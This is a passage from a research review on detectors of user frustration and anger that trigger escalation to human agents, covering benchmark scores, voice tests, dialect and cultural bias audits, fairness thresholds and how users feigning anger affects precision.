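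This explanation is tentative because the two groups contain only 30 and 24 messages, which the team chose by their scores. The team also found no clear advantage from the previous message in much smaller samples of three other languages. A detector of change also misses users who repeat a request in the same way. One person asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then "5 more", having marked the answer in between as dissatisfying. Anomaly detection gave the second request a low score because it closely resembled the first, but the trained classifier flagged it. The signs of breakdown that worked at IBM and Telepathy Labs partly measure similarity, so they might complement a measure of change.

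### Why self-reports are harder to match

Different base rates do not explain the much higher scores at Telepathy Labs. If 17.8% of the telephone conversations had involved frustration, as in the Tohoku data, Llama would still have had a precision of about 57% while finding 96% of them. The best methods in the Tohoku test averaged 33%.

This is partly because outside labellers miss feelings that users don't show. A detector that misses the same feelings is marked correct when outsiders supply the labels, but not when users do. In the experiment with social media posts described earlier, Li and colleagues found that even majority verdicts of people or language models agreed with the writers at a kappa of only 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The models generally agreed with each other more than the human labellers did. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that the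 writer would agree.

Other tests against users' own ratings have also produced low scores. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers 115 people who planned meals, gifts, trips and courses of study with AI assistants. The data include their ratings from 1 to 5 for 8,060 answers, of which 1,261 (16%) received a 3 or lower. Using general criteria, judges built on the small language model Qwen3-8B identified these low-rated answers with an F1 of 0.17 to 0.30, while flagging every answer would score about 0.27.

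F1 rose to 0.37 when the judge also received a summary of how the same person had rated answers in other kinds of task. The task is therefore difficult partly because people have different standards, which no general description of a bad answer can capture. The judges saw the assistant's answer but not the user's next message, so this test measures how well they predict dissatisfaction rather than how well they recognise it in a reaction.

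The pattern also holds for agents that carry out work. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,747 sessions that users of the software-writing agent OpenHands had rated from one to five stars. Their best model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect match. For three large language models that read the full record of each session, the correlation was between 0.14 and 0.23.

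The two most important features in their models were the sentiment of the user's messages and whether the agent had uploaded its code to the project, so emotional and outcome signals were both useful. But the two may overlap. In 20 low-rated sessions that the team read, negative sentiment often followed repeated failures, such as failed software tests or missing components. An outcome trigger could have counted those failures before the user complained.

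The source of the labels may not explain the whole gap. The telephone detectors judged whole conversations, while Saito and colleagues gave theirs at most two messages. With the same outside labels, GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.67 when it had only the last message of a telephone conversation. Dissatisfaction is also milder than frustration. Someone who wants a shorter biography may feel no anger and would not need a human to step in. A clean test would have users and outsiders label the same service conversations and then score one detector against both sets of labels, which neither team did.

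### Tests with voice

A user's voice may reveal frustration that the words don't show. In *Beyond Words*, Ma, Bartłomiejczyk and Zhang (2026) had 49 people try voice assistants in a laboratory and found correlations between features of their speech and the satisfaction they reported afterwards. This doesn't establish whether current systems can use such cues in real calls.

Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does the Voice Matter?*, using follow-up calls that an automated agent made to eye patients. About 59% of the patients' turns are one or two words long, compared with 13% in IEMOCAP, a collection of acted speech that researchers often use to test emotion detectors. The team labelled 714 turns from 30 calls chosen partly for low satisfaction ratings. Three listeners labelled the first 150 turns, and one listener labelled the rest. On those 150, pairs of listeners agreed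 at a kappa of 0.67 to 0.78, well above the 0.48 at Telepathy Labs, though the calculation left out turns that a listener had called inconclusive.

Working from transcripts, each of five language models flagged only three or four of the 39 one-word turns that listeners had labelled as frustrated. Two patients, one frustrated and the other not, both answered "Some of the time" to similar questions, and a reader could not tell them apart from those words alone. Context made little difference, unlike at Telepathy Labs. Adding the question that the patient was answering raised the number of frustrated one-word turns found in the first six calls from 2 of 21 to between 3 and 5. Sandbank and colleagues had treated one-word replies as a sign that nothing was wrong, which may be a safer assumption in typed chats than on the telephone.

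Some models caught more frustration when given the recording, but they also raised more false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to attend to how the patient spoke, flagged 23 of the 39 frustrated one-word turns. It also flagged 77 of the 278 that were not frustrated, so its precision on these turns was 23%. Without the instruction, it caught only 4 of the 39. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash also caught only 4, even with the instruction. A company that relies on a model to detect frustration from audio would have to test it again after every upgrade.

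The team also trained a detector on the sound of these calls. It reached a balanced accuracy of 72%, matching the best of the language models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of frustrated turns and other turns classified correctly, so guessing would score 50%. But in the 24 calls the team had added to the first six, the detector found none of the 18 frustrated one-word turns. A classifier that used only the number of words in each turn scored 57% overall, so part of any detector's apparent success may come from treating long turns as frustrated and short ones as calm.

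In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) investigated where the vocal signal gets lost. They generated speech for 353 tasks, each with neutral and frustrated wording and in a neutral and a frustrated voice. When the wording was neutral, none of the eight models recognised the frustrated voice in more than 3.1% of the recordings. The voice was only mildly frustrated, and human listeners judged only 65% of excerpts correctly. Still, they labelled 56% of the frustrated-voice excerpts as frustrated, while no model did so for more than 2%.

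Seven of the eight models detected strong anger in actors' voices in at least about three quarters of cases. In the two models whose internals the team could inspect, a simple classifier reading the part that processes sound could pick out the frustrated voice in 67% and 69% of pairs. At the point where the model produces its answer, this fell to 61% and 54%, the latter no better than chance. The information enters these models but has little influence on what they report. Frustrated wording, by contrast, led them to report frustration in 40% to 75% of recordings. Synthetic voices may differ from real ones, but the result agrees with the clinical calls in showing that current models judge frustration mostly by the words, even when they are given the audio.

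### What a good score leaves open

A label records that a user was frustrated, or that a judge would have liked a human to step in, but not whether a human would have solved the problem. These tests therefore don't measure *b*, the term in the threshold rule for the loss that a human would avert. A detector could find every frustrated caller and still be of little use if most of them wanted an appointment time that didn't exist. Measuring the benefit requires comparing similar conversations with and without a human, ideally by assigning the help at random.

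The best scores also come from complete conversations. Sandbank and colleagues classified each conversation after it ended and left real-time detection to future work. At Telepathy Labs, the language models performed poorly on conversations of up to three turns, which is all an early trigger has to work with. An offline test could measure early detection by giving the detector each conversation one turn at a time and reporting how soon it fires.

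Finally, the data leave out many users who gave up. The teams at IBM and Telepathy Labs excluded the shortest conversations, and only about 5% of interactions with OpenHands received a rating. Saito and colleagues had to discard 50 of 157 English conversations because the user left right after the dissatisfying answer. Those users sent no further message that could be checked for emotion, although a trigger based on the chatbot's answer could still have fired.

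## Audits across dialects, languages and cultures

An emotion detector's average score can hide large differences between groups of users, so auditors compare its errors group by group. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) audited seven detectors on African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own consistent grammar and vocabulary. The better detectors detected anger too often in AAVE and tended to miss joy and sadness.

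### False anger in African American Vernacular English

The team started with 5.8 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County from September 2010 to November 2014, and kept 2.7 million after removing very short ones and those with links. They scored each tweet for dialect density, which is how concentrated a dialect's features are in a text. Their software looked for features such as "be" for habitual actions ("I be out every Friday"), a missing "is" or "are" ("She a nurse") and "done" for completed actions. It scaled each feature's score to between 0 and 1 and took the average. Dialect density describes a text rather than its writer's race, but it rose with the share of African Americans in the neighbourhood a tweet came from, with a correlation of 0.68.

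The team sampled 875 of these tweets, about half of them with a dialect density of at least 0.07. Annotators rated each of seven emotions as absent, slight or strong. The reference labels for the dialect-dense tweets came only from three African American annotators who speak AAVE, because outsiders often misjudge its tone. For example, white readers may take "You're a fool" as an insult when the writer means it as banter. Agreement on anger had a kappa of 0.71 among these three annotators and 0.50 among the nine others.

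The seven detectors were a word list, two trained classifiers and four language models. Three had an average F1 of 0.20 or less, so the team compared error rates only for the other four. Each of the detectors compared falsely detected anger more than twice as often in dialect-dense tweets as in the rest.

| Model | Ratio of false anger rates | Flagged per 1,000 other tweets without anger | Flagged per 1,000 dialect-dense tweets without anger |
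|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 | about 70 | about 210 |
| Latimer | 2.6 | about 70 | about 180 |
| RoBERTa classifier | 2.3 | about 100 | about 240 |
| SpanEmo | 2.3 | 250 | 600 |

The figures for SpanEmo, a widely used classifier, are the rounded published rates of 25% and 60%. The other rows are estimates from each model's published ratio and its false positive rate over the whole sample. SpanEmo's rates are high partly because the team counted an emotion as present whenever its score reached 0.05, and a higher threshold would lower both. The threshold doesn't explain the gap for GPT-4o-mini, which named the emotions directly.

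Positive emotions showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4o-mini missed joy four times as often in dialect-dense tweets. SpanEmo missed sadness 3.1 times as often, and the other three models 1.3 to 1.5 times as often. These errors don't show up in averages over all emotions. SpanEmo's average precision was 0.33 on the whole sample and 0.35 on the dialect-dense tweets, so an auditor who checked only this number would have found no problem.

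Profanity seems to be part of the cause. The density score includes the n-word and compounds ending in "-ass", which AAVE speakers may use as intensifiers or in place of a pronoun. The team used regressions to measure how strongly each feature was associated with the emotions that each annotator and model reported. For the models, the association was strongest for the "-ass" compounds, at 0.24, followed by the n-word at 0.20. Both were 0.17 for the in-group annotators, whose labels were most strongly associated with the completed-action "done". The other annotators resembled the models, with 0.29 for the n-word. These are only associations, and all the features together explained about a quarter of the variation in SpanEmo's anger labels. Still, they suggest that a trigger built on a list of swear words would be especially unreliable for AAVE speakers.

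The effects of grammar and swearing are hard to separate in such an audit. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, examined a dataset that pairs AAVE tweets with standard English versions written by crowdworkers. They searched pairs for common swear words, and in over 10% the AAVE tweet contained more, because the crowdworkers had removed some. Dorn and colleagues did not use such pairs, but they counted profanity as part of the dialect, so their ratios combine the two effects. A user who swears in AAVE experiences the combined effect, but a company that wants to correct the detector needs to know how much each contributes.

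Adding examples to the prompts made little difference to the language models' general accuracy. The team tried no examples, three labelled examples, and three examples with explanations, and the average F1 changed by little more than one percentage point. The examples with explanations were tweets that authors who don't speak AAVE had misunderstood, and authors who do speak it wrote the reasoning. The average F1 doesn't measure the gap between dialects.

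Latimer is a version of GPT that its developers fine-tuned on folk tales, oral histories and grassroots publications to make it more inclusive. Its ratio for false anger was 2.6, only slightly below GPT-4o-mini's 2.8, and its ratio for false disgust was 2.3, compared with 2.9. Its average F1 was slightly worse, at 0.56 against 0.59. The inclusive training text helped somewhat, but a model trained this way would still falsely detect anger far more often in AAVE.

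The audit's three in-group annotators cannot represent all AAVE speakers, and for about a quarter of the dialect-dense tweets, the reference label came from only one of them. The result on sadness is weaker than the one on anger, because the annotators gave opposite extreme ratings for sadness in 26 tweets and for anger in only 4. The tweets are more than a decade old, and their writers were addressing other people in public, not asking an AI system for help. The language models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. The audit shows that popular detectors can have this fault, but a company would have to measure how large the fault is in its own conversations.

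The team also compared neighbourhoods, using the models that had processed all 2.7 million tweets. These models predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (median correlation 0.27) and less in those with more White residents (−0.51). Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the correlations could reflect differences in what people posted as well as model errors.

### Whether a false flag helps or harms

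If a company used SpanEmo to escalate conversations, it would wrongly flag 250 of every 1,000 messages without anger from the first group and 600 from the second. If errors were independent, a calm user who sent three messages would have a 58% chance of at least one false flag in the first group and a 94% chance in the second. If 5% of messages in each group were angry and SpanEmo detected 91% of those, as it did in the whole sample, 16% of flags would be correct in the first group and 7% in the second.

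Whether this hurts the user depends on what the company does with the flag. If a flag only brings a human sooner, AAVE speakers would get faster help and users of other dialects would wait longer. If the company uses anger flags to identify abusive customers, the same error could end a calm user's conversation or leave a warning on their account. Dorn and colleagues studied the classification but not its consequences, so which effect is more common can't be determined from their ratios.

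A human reviewer might not correct the error. The annotators who don't speak AAVE also put more weight on profanity, and the models generally agreed more with them than with the in-group annotators. A reviewer from outside the group may therefore see the label "angry", read the swear word that produced it, and confirm the mistake. This is the double counting described in the theory section. Even when the flag brings help, it can lead the human who responds to expect hostility from the customer.

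The same detector can also leave people in this group without help. SpanEmo missed 32% of the sadness in the whole sample. If the sad tweets were split evenly between the two halves, a ratio of 3.1 would mean it missed about 16% of them in one half and 48% in the other. It would then miss about 480 of 1,000 sad messages in AAVE, while wrongly detecting anger in 600 of 1,000 calm ones. Adjusting a single threshold for negative emotion can't fix both errors, because lowering it to catch more sadness would also add false detections of anger, and raising it would have the opposite effect.

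Research on depression has found a similar pattern. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) studied 868 Facebook users in the United States who had filled in a standard depression questionnaire, matching Black and White participants by age and gender. A model trained on White participants' posts made predictions that correlated with the questionnaire at 0.392 for other White participants, but at only 0.132 for Black participants. More severely depressed White participants used "I", "me" and "my" more often and wrote more self-critically, but Black participants showed neither pattern.

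The team suggested that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in markers the study didn't examine. De Freitas (2024) objected in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* that Facebook posts are highly public, and that people who face prejudice might express such feelings only in private. If so, a detector might do better in a private conversation with a chatbot. That would have to be tested on such conversations, because neither explanation makes it safe to rely on a detector developed from public posts.

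### Emotion across languages and cultures

Differences between languages can be even larger. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 100,000 short texts in 28 languages. Fluent speakers labelled the emotions that most people would think the writer felt. The team tested five language models, giving each eight examples. The best macro-F1 was 0.80 for Hindi, 0.73 for Latin American Spanish and 0.66 for English, but 0.33 for Swahili, 0.27 for Yoruba and 0.20 for Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique.

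These scores don't isolate the effect of language, because the texts differ too. The Hindi sentences were mostly written for the dataset and usually express one emotion, while the Yoruba ones come from the news. The Emakhuwa texts, however, are checked translations of Mozambican Portuguese texts. The best model scored 0.40 on the Portuguese versions, twice its score on the Emakhuwa ones. Because the content was the same, most of that gap probably comes from the model being worse at Emakhuwa, although the translation may have changed some of the emotion.

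Translating an English dataset and keeping its labels is a cheap way to build a detector for a new language, but the labels may not fit the translated text. *CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which roughly half of the machine translations from English to Chinese failed to preserve the original emotion. It also notes that some languages have no direct equivalent for a label; Tahitian, for example, has none for "sadness". *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), which describes a research competition in more than 30 languages, similarly criticizes datasets that rely on translation. If the test data is also translated and keeps its English labels, a detector may score well by reproducing English speakers' judgments in another language.

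To avoid this, Belay and colleagues wrote 400 questions about how a person would feel in everyday situations, such as after failing to tip a waiter. They translated the questions and then collected labels from at least five people in each of six countries. The possible labels were joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and no particular emotion. The majority labels from Germany and India matched on only 29% of the questions, and even the closest pairs of countries matched on only 55%. When asked about their parents arranging their marriage without consulting them, most people in the United States and the United Arab Emirates chose anger, while most in the other four countries chose no particular emotion. GPT-4 predicted anger for all six countries.

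*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of 10,962 examples in seven languages, some with pictures, covering 14 emotions. The researchers chose situations likely to produce different emotions in different cultures, and native speakers supplied the labels. The best of 17 models averaged 47% accuracy on the text examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 62% right in English and 30% in Japanese. The scores are low partly because the researchers selected difficult cases, so they don't measure how often a model would misjudge an ordinary message.

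The models usually chose intense emotions such as anger, fear and surprise too often, and quiet ones too rarely. In Japanese, they typically underpredicted sadness and embarrassment by about 20 percentage points of all answers. The pattern resembles the errors on AAVE, even though the two studies used different languages, models and tasks. This suggests that these models may generally overpredict anger and miss sadness, and do so more when they have learned less about a group's way of speaking.

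Both benchmarks test what people would feel in a situation, not how they would express it to a company. Two customers may be equally frustrated by a lost parcel, but one demands a refund while the other apologises for the trouble and asks whether the parcel might have been delayed. Where politeness favours the second way of complaining, an emotional trigger may miss frustration in a large share of users. The benchmarks contain no such complaints, so they can't measure how large that share is. Norms also differ in whether showing anger gets a better response, so users in some places have more reason to show it.

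The risk is plausible because, in the telephone tests described earlier, sentiment and emotion classifiers had trouble with polite language even among callers to one company. To test for it properly, researchers would collect service conversations in several languages, ask the users how frustrated they were, and compare how many of the frustrated users the detector found in each language. This matters more for distress, because the crisis simulations discussed later were only in English.

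### Voices, accents and second languages

Voice detectors can lose accuracy when used in a new language, even though anger tends to make people louder in many languages. Geng, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages*, using recordings of angry, happy, neutral and sad speech. A model trained on Mandarin identified 91.4% of the emotions in Mandarin but 62.8% in German. A model trained on German fell from 98.9% in German to 52.2% in Mandarin. Guessing among the four emotions would give 25%.

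People handled the change of language better than the models did. Six Mandarin speakers who had never learned German scored 79.5% in their own language and 73.3% in German. Six German speakers who had never learned Mandarin scored 91.7% in German and 82.6% in Mandarin. Some vocal cues therefore carry across languages, but the models used them less well than people did. One reason may be that Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, so a model has to separate the pitch that marks a word from the pitch that expresses emotion.

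However, the models' scores in their own language are probably inflated. All the German recordings came from one professional actor, so the German model may have learned his way of acting each emotion. *Beyond Accuracy* (Baah-Mensah and Owusu, 2026) retested published speech detectors on 21 combinations of model and dataset, with no speaker in both the training and test recordings. Accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. Part of the drop between Mandarin and German may therefore come from the change of speaker, which also happens with every new customer.

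Recordings of professional actors can also inflate a detector's accuracy. *MAJIC* (2026) reports that a leading audio method classified about 85% of emotions correctly for professional actors and 65% for people without training, whose different emotions sounded much more alike. On the improvised English conversations that Geng and colleagues also used, the best model reached only 67.7%, and the German listeners 73.6%. A company that sees a score above 90% for a voice detector should therefore ask whose voices it was tested on.

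Many telephone systems must also transcribe speech before a text detector can analyse it, and accents can cause errors at each step. *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (2026) reports an experiment in which language-identification software was tested on three collections of English speech by non-native speakers. The software recognised 93% of the clips as English in the collection with the weakest accents, but only 14% in the one with the strongest. When it was wrong, it usually chose the speaker's first language or a related one. A telephone system that relied on such an error would transcribe the call with the wrong language model and might lose both the user's meaning and any sign of emotion.

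Transcription is also less accurate for some speakers. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found that word error rates for second-language English were 1.5 to 2 times those for native speakers, and that this difference was more consistent than the differences between regional accents. *TRIDENT* (2025) cites an older comparison of five commercial systems, which found average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Newer systems may be narrowing such gaps. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), two speech models transcribed six accents with error rates of 5.8% to 9.1%, but the test used synthetic speech, which is likely to be clearer than a call from a busy street.

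A transcription error affects both kinds of trigger. It can delete the word that would have shown the caller's frustration, or insert a hostile word the caller never said. It can also make the system answer the wrong question, which gives a caller with an accent more reason to be frustrated. An outcome trigger that counts failed or repeated requests could detect such failures without interpreting the caller's tone.

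Second-language users may also be hard to judge in writing. Someone with a limited vocabulary might write a blunt request without meaning to be rude, or be unable to express how upset they are. A system could therefore overestimate or underestimate how upset they are. The accent studies can't measure either error because they test recognition of words rather than emotion.

### Labels from the users' own group

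One remedy is to train and test detectors on labels from people who share the users' dialect or culture. For speech, training on the target language can help. When Geng and colleagues trained their Mandarin-based model on German emotional speech, its accuracy on German rose from 62.8% to 98.5%, though this again involved a single actor. Training on local speech also helps with transcription. According to *TRIDENT*, a large general model got 89% of the words wrong in Jamaican Patois, while a smaller model fine-tuned on Patois got 30% wrong.

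The objection is that new labels can't reveal what users don't express. Rai and colleagues trained a second model only on posts by Black participants, but its predictions correlated with their depression at only 0.126. This was no better than the model trained on White participants, though both had a similar amount of training data. The experiment on social media posts described earlier also showed that sharing a background with the writer doesn't guarantee a correct reading.

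In-group labels are also expensive for a company whose customers speak dozens of dialects and languages, and the people who provide them may not be typical of their group. But the labels are still useful for testing, even where training on them doesn't help. Without the three in-group annotators, Dorn and colleagues would have had to treat outsiders' impressions of anger as correct, which could have hidden much of the disparity.

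### Separate thresholds for each group

Another option is to require a higher anger score before escalating a message in AAVE. This can follow from the threshold rule *c*/*b*. If a score of 0.6 corresponds to a 40% risk of a bad ending in one group but a 15% risk in another, a company that uses the same score threshold for both will call in humans at different levels of risk. The company should convert the scores into probabilities separately for each group, then apply the same *c*/*b* to both, which results in different thresholds for the raw scores.

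A company might instead choose thresholds that give every group the same false positive rate, but this can conflict with equal precision. Suppose a detector flags 80% of frustrated users and 10% of other users in each of two groups. If the chatbot serves one group worse, so that 10% of its members are frustrated compared with 5% of the other group, precision would be 47% in the first group and 30% in the second. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) observes that each fairness criterion reflects its own idea of equality, and that the choice between them depends on a society's values. For an escalation trigger, the choice should also depend on whether false flags or missed users cause more harm.

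A higher threshold also misses more real anger. If it cut SpanEmo's false positive rate for AAVE from 60% to 25%, some angry users the model now detects would no longer reach a human.

The main practical objection is that the company has to know each user's group. Most customers never state their race or dialect, so the company would have to ask or guess. Guessing is intrusive and often inaccurate. The three speech models in *The Voice Behind the Words* identified the right accent in 19.4% of recordings on average, barely above the 16.7% expected by chance. Even if much more accurate software recognised 70% of AAVE speakers, and the company cut the false anger rate for those it recognised from 60% to 25%, the rate for all AAVE speakers would still be 35.5%.

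A system can use dialect density to adjust the escalation threshold for each message without guessing the writer's race. But Dorn and colleagues' density score counts profanity, so a furious customer who starts swearing would raise the threshold for escalation. A score used for this purpose would need to exclude profanity. Many people also change how they write during a conversation, so their threshold would change from one message to the next.

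*Online Learning with Multiple Fairness Regularizers via Graph-Structured Feedback* (2025) explains that a system that never receives a person's group can still treat groups differently, because other features are related to it. It also notes that group criteria guarantee only averages. An AAVE speaker may therefore still get repeated false flags after the company has equalised false-flag rates across groups. A reasonable compromise is to ask a sample of volunteers for their background and use the answers only to audit the detector. This reveals a disparity without requiring the system to classify every customer.

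### Comparison with the user's own baseline

A detector could also compare each message with the user's usual way of writing. Somebody who swears in every message would not trigger an escalation by swearing again, and the system wouldn't need to identify their dialect. The Tohoku test found a possible benefit from this kind of comparison in English chats.

*Audio2Face-3D* (2025), which describes software for animating digital faces, compares two ways of adapting a voice emotion detector to a speaker. One uses a single neutral recording, and the other retrains the detector on one to three labelled recordings of each emotion. The neutral recording noticeably improved accuracy, but retraining improved it more. *Few-shot Personalization via In-Context Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) cites earlier work in which samples of every emotion were also more useful than a neutral sample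 alone.

A customer-service system can rarely get those samples, because it can't collect examples of a new caller's angry speech before the call. The first message may already be angry, and if the system uses it as the baseline, it will miss the anger until the tone changes. Quiet distress is even harder to detect, because a user who has been low for weeks may write the same way every day. Storing emotional profiles would provide a longer baseline, but many users would not want a company to keep such a record.

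A change in style can also cause detector errors. *TRIDENT* draws on research into speakers who return to their home dialect under mental strain. For such a user, the switch could be a useful sign of trouble, but it would also put the conversation in the dialect where the detector is least accurate. A personal baseline therefore works best for correcting for stable habits, such as a blunt style or frequent swearing, when the company already has some calm messages from the same user.

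### Signals that don't depend on tone

Some of these difficulties disappear if the system escalates when the service fails. Harvey and colleagues audited Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, and found that it gave lower-quality answers to prompts in minoritised English dialects, and that typos made the difference worse. Users of these dialects may therefore need a human more often, whether or not a detector judges their anger correctly. A trigger based on service failure would bring in a human for them more often, and the higher rate would reflect a real need.

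But an outcome trigger works equally well across dialects only if the system can recognise failure in each of them. A system that counts repeated requests may miss a repeat phrased in unfamiliar grammar, and a chatbot that misunderstands a question may record its irrelevant answer as a success. Even an explicit request can go unrecognised. Harvey and colleagues recount how the Louisiana Supreme Court treated Warren Demesme's request for a "lawyer, dawg" as an ambiguous reference to a "lawyer dog". A company's dialect audit should also cover requests for a human, so that a user who asks plainly in AAVE doesn't have to sound angry to reach one.

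## Models and experiments on feigned and hidden emotion

The users in the tests and audits above had no reason to fake their emotions. When a system transfers angry users to a human, a calm user who wants a human benefits from sounding angry. MIT Technology Review's *Accentuate the Positive* (2004) described telephone software from the University of Southern California that could identify irritated callers, with up to 85% accuracy, and transfer them to an operator. In The Irish Times' *Phone rage could be thing of the past*, the phonetics lecturer Martin Barry warned that people might swear from the start to reach a real person.

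A trigger can also give users in crisis a reason to hide their despair, if showing it may lead to a call to a relative or the police.

### Anger as a signal

Strategic classification studies classifiers whose subjects can change the data used to classify them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury chooses a rule. The Contestant learns about the rule and may alter their features if the benefit of a better verdict outweighs the burden of the change. The Jury should therefore choose the rule that works best after people have responded to it, which may differ from the rule that was most accurate on the original data.

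Suppose a detector scores anger from 0 to 100, and a company wants to call a human for everyone whose true score is at least 60. Users will exaggerate by up to 20 points to get a human, so with the threshold at 60, everyone whose true score is at least 40 can get one. Raising the threshold to 80 restores the intended group, because only users at 60 or above can reach it. But a user at 60 now has to act much angrier than they are. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) uses the term "social burden" for the effort demanded of people who truly qualify, and criticizes earlier work for ignoring it.

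The higher threshold also works only if exaggerating is equally hard for everyone. A user who finds open complaint shameful, or who lacks the vocabulary for it in a second language, may have a true score of 70 and never reach 80, while a practised complainer can reach 80 from a true score of 50. Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal methods for one natural class of cost functions, which describe how hard it is to exaggerate by a given amount. For cost functions in general, they proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. More data may not help either, because *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) proves that a class of rules that can ordinarily be learned from examples may stop being learnable once people respond strategically, even when the cost functions are very simple.

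A display of anger is better evidence of real anger when it is harder to fake. A costly signal separates genuine senders from pretenders if the burden of sending it outweighs the reward only for pretenders. Cheap talk carries no such burden, so it is credible only when the sender has no reason to mislead. An angry sentence with three exclamation marks takes a few seconds to type whether or not the writer is furious, so it is close to cheap talk. The user's interests also differ from the company's, because the company pays for the call and a user with a trivial question may want a human anyway.

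Sitting through four wrong answers is a harder signal to fake, because a calm user would have to deliberately waste the time that a frustrated user has already spent.

### How feigning lowers precision

If 100 of 1,000 users are frustrated, a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate flags 80 frustrated users and 90 calm ones, so its precision is 47%. If a tenth of the 900 calm users feign anger and the detector flags 80% of them, it flags 72 of these users and 81 of the other 810 calm users. Precision then falls to 34% (80 of 233).

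| Calm users who feign anger | Users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | 47% |
| 10% | 233 | 34% |
| 50% | 485 | 16% |
| All | 800 | 10% |

In the last row, precision equals the base rate, so a flag carries no information. If the frustrated users' conversations are the ones that would end badly, and the company's threshold is the 20% used earlier, calling a human for every flag starts to cost more than it saves well before that, once about 37% of calm users feign frustration.

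Frustrated users lose help sooner if staff are scarce. Suppose staff can take only 170 conversations, the original number. If they choose at random from the 233 flagged, they reach about 58 of the 80 frustrated users they would otherwise have helped. The 20 frustrated users the detector missed get no help in either case.

The assumed 80% success rate for feigners may be too low for voice, since most models in the tests by Luo and colleagues recognised strong acted anger but rarely a mildly frustrated tone. Well-acted anger might therefore set off a trigger more reliably than real frustration does. If recall were 50%, every calm user feigned and 80% of them succeeded, precision would be 6.5%, and a flag would be slight evidence that the user was calm. But frustrated users can exaggerate too, which would raise recall and partly offset the loss of precision.

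### Experiments on whether anger pays

Anger wins concessions in many negotiation experiments. Jang and Bottom, in *Tactical Anger in Negotiation*, explain that people concede because they take the anger to mean that the other side has reached its limit. The effect disappears if they have a strong alternative to a deal or think the anger is insincere. But in 85% of the studies covered by one review, the angry party was a computer program or somebody working for the experimenters, and only 6% of the studies tied payment directly to the outcome. Most of these studies therefore measured how people respond to scripted anger, not whether someone who fakes anger gets a better outcome.

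Jang and Bottom studied feigned anger in 66 pairs of people who negotiated a software contract by instant message for real money. They told some buyers to express anger and others to stay neutral, and paid them a bonus of up to $2.50 if the seller perceived the assigned emotion. Of the 37 buyers told to act angry, 11 were so unconvincing that they earned no bonus. Acting angry won buyers no significant concessions. It reduced the sellers' trust and damaged the work that followed the deal, which left the angry buyers with less in the end.

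Two other papers reported similar results. *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (2013) compared faked anger, felt anger and no emotion. Faked anger made the other side demand more because they trusted the negotiator less. Felt anger made them demand less because the negotiator seemed tougher. In *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation*, faked anger brought little benefit and caused "blowback", a cycle in which the pretence produced real anger and reduced trust on both sides.

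These penalties depend on a person noticing the pretence and resenting it, which a detector doesn't do. A user can therefore feign anger at the machine and be polite to the human who takes over. People may also have fewer scruples about feigning anger at a machine. In two experiments with 848 people, reported in *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal, 2022), participants cheated for money about three times as much when interacting with a machine as with a person. However, most of the people Jang and Bottom surveyed were unwilling to feign anger in a negotiation, and many thought it unethical. They were unwilling mainly because the pretence made them generally uncomfortable, beyond any doubt that it would work. It is unknown how much of that discomfort remains when the listener is a chatbot.

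Anger can also affect what a customer gets after reaching a human. In *When and Why a Squeakier Wheel Gets More Grease*, Glikson, Rees and colleagues asked business students to act as bank employees and compensate a customer who complained about a commission. Both versions of the complaint were angry, but one added exclamation marks, "How dare you!" and a demand for immediate payment. The team expected the response to depend on power distance, the extent to which people accept inequalities of power and status.

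| Participants | Milder anger | Stronger anger |
|---|---|---|
| Israel (low power distance) | $132 | $259 |
| Singapore (high power distance) | $218 | $76 |
| US students with low power distance | $67 | $129 |
| US students with high power distance | $166 | $87 |

The paper gives conflicting sample sizes for Israel and Singapore, but the same pattern appeared among the 131 American students, whose attitudes the team measured individually. Participants with low power distance paid more because they found the stronger anger threatening, and those with high power distance paid less because they found it inappropriate. *Cultural Variance in the Interpersonal Effects of Anger in Negotiations* similarly found that anger drew larger concessions from European Americans and smaller ones from Asians and Asian Americans.

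In a last experiment, Glikson and colleagues told 65 service workers with low power distance that customers could not harm them. When a customer complained about a $30 overdraft fee, these workers offered $28 for milder anger and $21 for stronger anger. The reward for stronger anger therefore seems to depend on workers' fear, which an employer can reduce. The experiments used written scenarios and imaginary money. Every customer was angry, so the results don't show whether anger earns more than politeness.

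An emotional trigger rewards intensity everywhere, because it brings in a human whenever the score is high, regardless of how local staff view shouting. In a place like Singapore, a customer might have to show rage to reach a person, who might then offer less because of the anger.

### Evidence from telephone menus and chatbots

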